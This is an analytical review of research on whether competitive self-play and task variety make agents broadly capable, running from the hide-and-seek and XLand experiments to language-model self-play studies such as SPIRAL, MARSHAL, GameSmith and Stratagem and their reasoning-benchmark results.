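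A second experiment also weakens the case for a link between competitive skill and competence. The researchers trained agents from each of the six stages of strategy on the same tasks. On Lock and Return, agents from later stages did better, with the last stage 20% ahead of the first. On Object Counting, agents from the first stage did best, and this ability disappeared with further training. On the two building tasks, agents from the first stage did about as well as the rest, although they had not yet learned to use tools.

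These tests may understate what the agents knew. Before each test, the researchers replaced the network's final layer with random weights, which may have erased part of the connection between recognising a situation and acting on it. But the tasks were very similar to hide-and-seek, so a broadly competent agent should have found them easy to learn.

The agents coped better with changes to the game itself. Their scores fell only gradually when the researchers added more hiders, ramps or boxes than in training.

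Competition had one clear advantage over count-based exploration, which required the researchers to decide in advance what was worth exploring. Exploring agents moved the boxes a lot when the researchers counted only box positions, but much less when they counted complete situations, including the boxes' rotation and speed. In hide-and-seek, agents had a reason to move the boxes because doing so helped them against their opponents.

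### XLand

DeepMind's XLand has far more variety. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a combination of a world, a goal for each player and a set of co-players. Goals combine simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. Depending on the players' goals, a game can be fully cooperative, fully competitive or anything in between. The terrain alone can take more than 10¹⁶ forms on a 9×9 grid. An agent sees its own goal but not those of the other players.

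Most of these tasks would teach a given agent little, because they are too easy or too hard. The system therefore tried each task ten times and used it for training only if the agent rarely got a high score, the agent usually did better than a player that moved at random, and the random player did badly. Training ran for five generations. Each new generation began by imitating the best agent of the previous one, and its co-players included earlier agents.

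The first two generations of agents learned by a solitary kind of self-play, in which each was rewarded for reaching a goal, then for undoing it, then for reaching it again. This taught them to explore, but not to keep a goal satisfied for long.

Stooke and colleagues reported percentiles of the agent's scores because an average would have hidden complete failures on a small share of the tasks. For each goal, they took the agent's score with the co-players that made the goal hardest and divided it by the best such score that any mixture of known agents could reach. A 10th percentile of 82%, for example, means that the agent reached at least 82% of that best score on nine goals out of ten.

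| Result on held-out tasks | After generation 2 | After generation 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any reward | 91% | 95% |
| 10th percentile | 23% | 82% |
| 50th percentile | 79% | 112% |

Scores can exceed 100% because the reference comes from other trained agents, which do not play perfectly. The test set had 1,678 combinations of worlds and games, each with seven choices of co-player. All the tasks on which the final agent never scored were also impossible for humans. However, a task counts as having any reward if the agent is rewarded at just one of 900 steps, so the percentiles are better evidence of competence.

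The team also wrote 42 tasks by hand and kept them out of training. One was hide-and-seek, which later versions of the agent played better than earlier ones, both as hider and as seeker. The game was partly familiar, because training included tasks in which the agent had to keep another player in view while that player pursued a different goal.

Some of the hand-written tasks showed the limits of this breadth. The agent fell into chasms it could not escape, which never happened in its training worlds. It also could not build several ramps in a row or lead a co-player following it to a particular place. In one episode, in a world without ramps, it threw objects around until a slab landed against a high ledge, then froze the slab in place and climbed up. Stooke and colleagues note that the throwing could have been a search for a solution or a habit of moving things around when stuck.

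The agent also learned new tasks quickly. The researchers trained it for 100 million more steps, or about 30 minutes, on each of several hand-written tasks. Its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum, while a network that started from random weights reached only 9% after the same training. In the earlier notation, A(n) − B(n) was 68 percentage points, a much larger benefit than in hide-and-seek. By Chollet's standard, this efficiency depended on a great deal of earlier experience. Even the agents in one of the team's smaller experiments trained for 20 billion steps, 200 times as many as the fine-tuning.

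### Competition or variety

XLand's agents and the hide-and-seek agents all trained against competitors, but XLand's had a huge range of tasks while the hide-and-seek agents had only one. The difference in transfer suggests that task variety matters more than competition. However, the two projects also used different networks, learning algorithms and tests, which could explain some of the difference.

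The XLand team removed several parts of its method to measure how much each contributed. The 10th-percentile score fell by about 65% without the system for choosing training tasks, and by only about 20% without the system that adjusted the training settings. Task selection was therefore very important, but the system also selected more competitive games and stronger opponents as training went on, so removing it changed the amount of competition as well. A run with the same worlds and goals but no competitors would separate the effect of competition from the effect of task selection.

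Baker and colleagues kept the competition in hide-and-seek but reduced the variety, then counted how many of the six strategies appeared.

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9, varied shapes | Random | None | 2 |
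| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

In the environment with the least variety, the arms race stopped after two strategies, even though the opponents were still learning. Removing the walls made the biggest difference, but it also took away something to build against. In a simpler environment, where the inside walls stayed in the same place and only the doors moved, the agents still went through four strategies. The richness of the environment may therefore matter as well as its variety.

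MAESTRO, a training method that Samvelyan (2024) describes in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, varies the opponent and the environment together. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each opponent, a collection of environments in which the learner has high regret, meaning the learner could have done much better. It then trains the learner on these pairs of opponents and environments.

Choosing the opponent and the environment separately can miss the pair that exposes an agent's worst weakness. Suppose an agent's regret against opponent A is 0.5 in both an open arena and a maze, while its regret against opponent B is 0 in the arena and 0.9 in the maze. On average, A seems more useful than B, with a regret of 0.5 compared with 0.45, and the maze seems more useful than the arena. Choosing each separately therefore gives A in the maze, where the agent's regret is 0.5, instead of B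 in the maze, where it is 0.9.

Samvelyan applied MAESTRO to laser tag and car racing, then tested the agents in human-designed arenas and on Formula 1 tracks, none of which they had seen in training. The tests involved new situations and new co-players, but the goals stayed the same, so even a perfect result would show only that the agents could play the games they had trained on under new conditions.

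Researchers could test whether competition produces broad competence by training four agents for the same number of steps. Two would train on one task and two on many, and in each pair one agent would face opponents that learn and the other would face opponents that stay fixed. They could then measure how quickly each agent learns new tasks. If competition produces breadth, the agents with learning opponents should learn faster, even when they trained on only one task. If variety is enough, the two agents trained on many tasks should learn equally quickly. The Overcooked results already show that variety can help without competition, though only with the same task in new kitchens.

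### A pretrained model plays hide-and-seek

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, 2026) returned to hide-and-seek with GPT-6 Astra, a model already trained on vast amounts of data. One hider prepared the scene, then one seeker took over. Each saw only first-person images and acted by writing short Python programs. After every round of five games, each player reviewed its own attempts and added lessons to a written playbook for use in the next round.

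The hiders had built a shelter by round 4, within about 20 games, and the seekers had used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10, within about 50. In 2019, these behaviours took 25 million and 100 million games. Chi and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison of learning efficiency. The 2019 agents started from random weights and had to discover what boxes and ramps can do. GPT-6 Astra started with knowledge of objects and tools, and mainly had to learn how to use it in this environment. Its training data may also have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment.

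The result shows that an agent can reach these strategies without a long competition if it brings enough knowledge from elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that the playbooks helped, because the figures come from one recorded run and there is no comparison with agents that played the same number of games without a playbook. The written lessons may have led to the shelter and the ramp, or the model may have found them after a few tries anyway.

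The same procedure evidently also helped agents improve without an opponent. In four other environments, agents had to keep a dog engaged, get two cars across a one-lane bridge, herd sheep into a pen and move rocks with a wheel loader. Over four rounds, the time to cross the bridge fell from 71 to 41 seconds, and the herding score rose from 60 to 88 out of 100. The loader's score went from 30 to 0, back to 30 and then to 91. Each round had only one attempt, so some of these changes may be luck.

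GPT-6 Astra's broad competence in this experiment came mostly from its earlier training. Practice changed only its notes, so the experiment cannot show whether competition would make the model itself more capable. Each playbook covered a single environment, and Chi and colleagues did not test whether lessons from hide-and-seek would help an agent drive the loader.

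## Self-play on games and the reasoning of language models

Other researchers have updated the model's weights instead of giving it a written playbook. They had language models play games against themselves, trained them on the results, and then tested them on mathematics and science questions, which are very different from the games. In the best-known case, a model solved competition mathematics problems better after training on tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a bargaining game.

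A language model has already learned from a great deal of mathematical text before self-play begins, whereas the hide-and-seek agents of 2019 started from random weights. If the model's score rises after self-play, the games may have created a new ability or made the model more reliable at using one it already had.

### Bargaining over books, hats and balls

An early experiment, in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, used GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. Two players see the same five to seven books, hats and balls but value them differently. They exchange messages, then each privately lists the items to take. If the two lists do not add up to the whole collection, both players score nothing. Otherwise, a player whose own items are worth X, and whose partner's are worth Y, receives

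X + λY

With λ = 1 the players share a total score, with λ = 0 each is scored only on its own items, and with λ = −1 the game is strictly competitive.

In each round, the model played 500 games with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the dialogues that scored above average. After ten rounds, its average score with a copy of itself had risen from 0.7 to 12.1 in the cooperative version and from 0.4 to 5.8 when λ was 0. It also scored much higher with people.

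Most of the improvement came from completing more games. The untrained model reached a valid agreement with its copy in only 6.8% of games, while the trained models did so in more than 90%. In games with people where λ was 0, scores tended to rise over the rounds, but this trend disappeared when the researchers excluded failed negotiations. Even after training, only 49% of those games ended in a split that could not be changed to help one player without hurting the other. The model learned to follow the rules and keep track of the items, but apparently did not learn to bargain better.

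Strictly competitive play helped least. The model agreed more often with copies of itself, but it did no better against GPT-4 and failed to reach agreement in about 95% of preliminary games with people. It had learned to list the items its opponent should receive instead of the items it should receive itself. Two copies that both do this still produce matching lists, so self-play did not expose the mistake.

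This version of the game also offered little to learn. A player who claims every item never scores below zero, because the claim either fails or wins the whole collection. Both players have this option, so the value of the game is zero and claiming everything is an equilibrium strategy. The poor result is therefore weak evidence about competitive games in which a player has to play well to avoid losing.

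### How SPIRAL trains a model

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used three competitive games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Simple Negotiation, two players trade resources they value differently, and the player whose holdings gain more value wins. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about four billion parameters. A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

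For each game, a program describes the position in words. The model writes its reasoning and then a move, and the program applies the move and describes the new position to the other player. The same network plays both sides, and its prompt specifies which side it is playing. The only reward is the result of the game, scored as 1, 0 or −1. The update then makes each player's reasoning and moves more or less likely.

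The size of the update depends on how much better the result was than usual. For each game and each seat, the system keeps a running average of results, b. After a game with result R, it computes

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, then advantage = R − b

If the first player's average reward in tic-tac-toe is 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4, a win has an advantage of about 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. If both seats shared one average, the model would get too much credit for winning from the easier seat.

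Without these separate averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning. Its responses shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, with some consisting only of a move such as "bet", and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

With them, scores rose on all five models tested. The table shows averages over eight tests, six in mathematics and two in science and other subjects. For the middle column, each model instead learned to imitate 25,000 winning performances from games the larger Qwen3-32B played against itself.

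| Starting model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason at length, gained only 2.0 and 1.4. One would expect this if self-play and ordinary further training bring out much the same abilities.

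Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, about nine-tenths of the gain from training on all three games. With three cards and a few betting decisions, the game is probably too simple to teach competition mathematics, but it might teach a model to work through the possible cases before it answers. To look for such habits, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions. The same habits therefore occur in both settings, although the model could have learned them from text and only come to use them more often during training.

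### Learning against fixed opponents

Liu and colleagues also trained models against opponents that did not learn. Training against a player that moved at random collapsed. Training against either of two fixed language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, produced early gains that then levelled off, and it improved reasoning less than self-play did.

They attribute this to the difficulty of the opponent. Between steps 16 and 384 of training, the win rate against Gemini rose from 0% to 62.5%. In self-play, the model won 51–52% of its games against a version from 16 steps earlier, so its opponent stayed about as strong as the model. The win rates alone are weak evidence for this explanation, because two copies that learned nothing would also split their games evenly. The difference in reasoning scores is better evidence.

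Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, made a similar comparison with Qwen3-4B, a model that already had reasoning training. They trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, and tested them on a harder game related to each: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em and Simple Hanabi. A model trained by self-play on all three training games improved by 28.7% in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9% in Simple Hanabi.

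The comparison used models trained on a single game, either by self-play or against a fixed expert program. The table gives average scores on the study's normalised scale. Where it gives two scores, one is for games in which the model moved first and the other for games in which it moved second.

| Test game | Tic-tac-toe, self-play | Tic-tac-toe, fixed opponent | Kuhn poker, self-play | Kuhn poker, fixed opponent |
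|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 75.3 / 32.1 | 88.0 / 42.0 | 69.9 / 25.5 | 0 / 0 |
| Kuhn poker | 74.2 / 3.4 | 63.2 / 28.8 | 79.0 / 22.5 | 76.2 / 15.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | 50.5 | 34.9 | 45.0 | 0 |
| Connect Four | 30.7 / 14.9 | 20.4 / 5.7 | 27.6 / 12.7 | 0 / 0 |
| Leduc Hold'em | 58.4 / 27.7 | 47.4 / 35.6 | 63.9 / 62.1 | 0 / 0 |
| Simple Hanabi | 29.8 | 12.2 | 29.4 | 0 |

The tic-tac-toe model trained against a fixed opponent did better than the self-play version at tic-tac-toe, and at both poker games when it moved second. It did worse in the remaining tests, so self-play transferred more broadly overall but was not better in every game.

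The Kuhn poker model trained against a fixed opponent scored zero in all five other games, even in another form of poker. Yuan and colleagues call this a collapse of strategy, but even a weak player should sometimes manage to play a card in Mini Hanabi, so the model may have stopped giving valid moves in any game but its own. The expert opponents also differed from self-play opponents in strength, not only in that they didn't learn. Training against a varied pool of fixed opponents, which helped against outsiders in Alpha-Kitten, might have avoided some of these failures.

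MARSHAL's gains on reasoning tests were small when the model worked alone. The model trained on all three games averaged 62.8 on seven tests, up from 60.7 for the original model. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 39.4 to 34.9. A SPIRAL model averaged 63.8 on the same seven tests.

The gains were larger when several copies of the model worked together. The average rose from 72.5 to 76.0 in a system where copies debate an answer, and from 79.1 to 82.2 in AutoGen, where they cooperate. The largest single gain, 10 points on the AIME mathematics competition, amounts to three of 30 problems. Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games prepare it for teamwork. But in AutoGen, the model trained only on Kuhn poker, a competitive game, did exactly as well as the one trained only on Mini Hanabi, a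 cooperative game.

### GameSmith's controls

SPIRAL and MARSHAL each used three games. To get more, *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to invent two-player zero-sum games and write code for their rules. Fixed templates handled the rewards and hidden information. A second language model wrote its own version of each game from the same description, and the two versions had to agree on every outcome. When the researchers deliberately reversed the code that decides who wins, only this check caught the error, because the games still ended normally and the rewards still summed to zero.

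Of 80 proposed games, 26 passed all the checks. These and SPIRAL's three games formed 29 families with 336 variants, which differed in rules, board size or wording.

Training had two stages. The first was distillation, in which a smaller model learns to reproduce the output of a larger one, the teacher. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, played the games against itself, and the smaller model imitated its reasoning and moves. In the second stage, the smaller model learned from its own self-play.

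SPIRAL's running averages become unreliable when a model meets each of several hundred variants only a few times. Li and colleagues therefore estimated the usual result of a game as

b = (n·ȳ + κm) / (n + κ)

Here ȳ is the average result of the n other games in the current batch with the same rules, size and seat, m is a prediction based on results from similar variants, and κ sets how much weight the prediction gets. In a typical case, with κ = 4 and n = 4, ȳ and m count equally. With only one other game, the prediction would get 80% of the weight.

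The table shows averages over 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic, and keeping track of objects and positions. The middle four columns show results for alternative forms of distillation from the same teacher. All used the same amount of training text except the one without reasoning, which kept only the teacher's moves.

| Starting model | Before | Moves only | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's games | GameSmith's games | GameSmith's games, then self-play |
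|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 28.8 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 13.3 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 8.4 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 17.7 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

Qwen3-4B-Base improved by 19.4 points in total, with 17.0 (88%) coming from distillation and 2.4 from self-play. Imitating the same teacher on ordinary problems gave 15.3 points, so most of the distillation gain did not depend on games. Using games instead added 1.7 points. Games and self-play together therefore account for about 4.1 points, roughly a fifth of the improvement.

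The non-game data was a strong baseline because it contained only solutions that the teacher got right, to problems with known answers, and 43% of it was competition mathematics. GameSmith needed no answer key, yet its distilled model scored higher on mathematics (45.7 compared with 40.6). On Mistral-Nemo, however, the non-game data was better by 5.8 points, and imitating play in SPIRAL's three games did not help.

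The gain from self-play is less certain than the gain from distillation. The self-play scores come from selected checkpoints, which tends to inflate them, whereas the distilled models were scored at the end of training. On Qwen3-4B-Base, every checkpoint tested was above the starting point, so some of the gain is probably real. But the gain was only 0.9 points on Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 on GLM-4-9B.

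Li and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's self-play method on its original three games after distillation. This added between 0.2 and 1.9 points across the four models, far less than the roughly ten points SPIRAL reported when starting from Qwen base models. The tests differ, but the pattern is again that self-play on simple games adds little once a model has learned to reason through problems.

### Four families of games or twenty-three

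Li and colleagues also varied the number of game families while keeping the amount of teacher play constant. The distilled Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 59.1 with four families and 63.5 with 23, with the largest gain between four and eight. When they kept all 29 families and varied the amount of play, the average rose from 57.0 to 62.3 by about 1,000 recorded performances, then stayed flat.

Variety therefore mattered more than quantity beyond a fairly small number of examples, which fits the XLand results. However, both experiments measured distillation, so they show that more varied demonstrations help but don't show whether self-play on more games does. The gains also levelled off quickly, which suggests that the games brought out existing abilities, since 1,000 examples are very little practice compared with a language model's earlier training.

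### Does plain self-play teach game-specific habits?

When the reward is for winning, all reasoning that leads to a win is rewarded equally. A poker player might win by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the possible hands and comparing the expected results, but only the second method is useful in mathematics. In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) argue that plain self-play therefore tends to teach habits that do not transfer.

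Their remedy keeps SPIRAL's games but has GPT-4 read the reasoning and give two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the reasoning would apply outside the game. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the reasoning develops from turn to turn. The new advantage is

φ · (SPIRAL's advantage) + 0.2ψ

If a player wins with reasoning that applies only to the game, φ is near 0 and the win has almost no effect on training.

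Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL's official code, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. On the eight tests from the SPIRAL paper, their published scores average 33.1 for the base model, 37.5 for SPIRAL and 43.3 for Stratagem. Stratagem scored higher than SPIRAL on all but one test. Some of the tests are small, though, and Stratagem's 10-point lead on the 2024 AIME is again a difference of only three problems.

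The study's human ratings cast doubt on the stronger form of the claim. Five annotators rated reasoning samples from the games without knowing which model had written them. On a five-point scale of abstraction, the base model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06. Plain self-play had made the reasoning less tied to the game, though not as much as the new method did.

Stratagem's advantage may also come from GPT-4 rather than from better use of the games. Its training uses GPT-4's scores, which reflect a stronger model's judgement of good reasoning, and plain self-play has no such signal. A run that used GPT-4's scores and ignored who won would show how much the games contribute.

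The rerun is a partial replication of SPIRAL. It found a gain of 4.4 points on the same model, whereas SPIRAL reported 10.5. The rerun used about 30 GPU-hours on slower hardware, compared with roughly 200 in the original, so shorter training could explain the difference.

### Bringing out ability or creating it

Part of the improvement may come from better formatting, since a correct answer gets no credit if the scoring program cannot read it. Formatting probably explains much of the progress in the games. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, while a player that moved at random won 24.5%, so the model was probably losing many games through invalid moves. An instruction-tuned model that Liu and colleagues tested for comparison won an average of 57.6% of its matches across six games, close to the base model's 59.5% after self-play.

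Formatting is unlikely to explain the whole gain on reasoning tests. The Qwen base models received worked examples in their prompts on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro (a broad test of academic knowledge), while the trained models did not. Training still raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 9.5 points on GPQA-Diamond and 11.3 points on MMLU-Pro.

GameSmith's moves-only models show that the reasoning matters. They learned the required answer format but scored far below the untrained models, because they answered immediately in about 99% of cases. Three of the four often gave answers in the form of a game move. This control taught the models to skip reasoning as well as to use the format, so it does not show how many of the base models' correct answers were unreadable. Rescoring the original responses by hand would show how many were.

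Studies are also hard to compare because they use different prompts and scoring rules. Before any training, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 73.4 on the MATH-500 test in SPIRAL, 65.8 in Stratagem and 63.2 in GameSmith. This 10.2-point spread on one test is nearly as large as SPIRAL's average gain, so only comparisons within one study are informative.

Learning to reason at all before answering probably matters more than learning to reason at greater length, and may account for much of what GameSmith's models gained from either kind of distillation. Longer reasoning could also explain some of the gains, because a model that writes more steps often solves more problems. But in SPIRAL, responses stayed at about 1,300–1,500 characters while the score for general reasoning rose from 40% to 47%, and MARSHAL's reward favoured shorter responses.

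A teacher's knowledge cannot explain SPIRAL's results, because the model learned from its own games and did better than models that imitated Qwen3-32B. A teacher's knowledge could explain most of GameSmith's gain, though perhaps not because the teacher supplied facts. After distillation from games, Qwen3-4B-Base improved from 42.9 to 49.6 on the two knowledge tests, slightly more than after distillation from ordinary problems. The games contain no physics or biology, so the model was probably making better use of knowledge it already had.

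This and the small gains on models that had already learned to reason suggest that most of the improvement probably comes from bringing out existing ability, though some new ability may also have developed. The main scores in SPIRAL and GameSmith measure how often a single attempt succeeds, which either effect can increase.

Repeated attempts can help to separate the two. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

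1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it at least once in 64 attempts about 96% of the time. If self-play raised that chance to 50%, the model's average score on the problem would rise tenfold, even though the base model could already find the solution. If the trained model regularly solved problems that the base model failed in thousands of attempts, that would be much stronger evidence that it had learned something new from the games.
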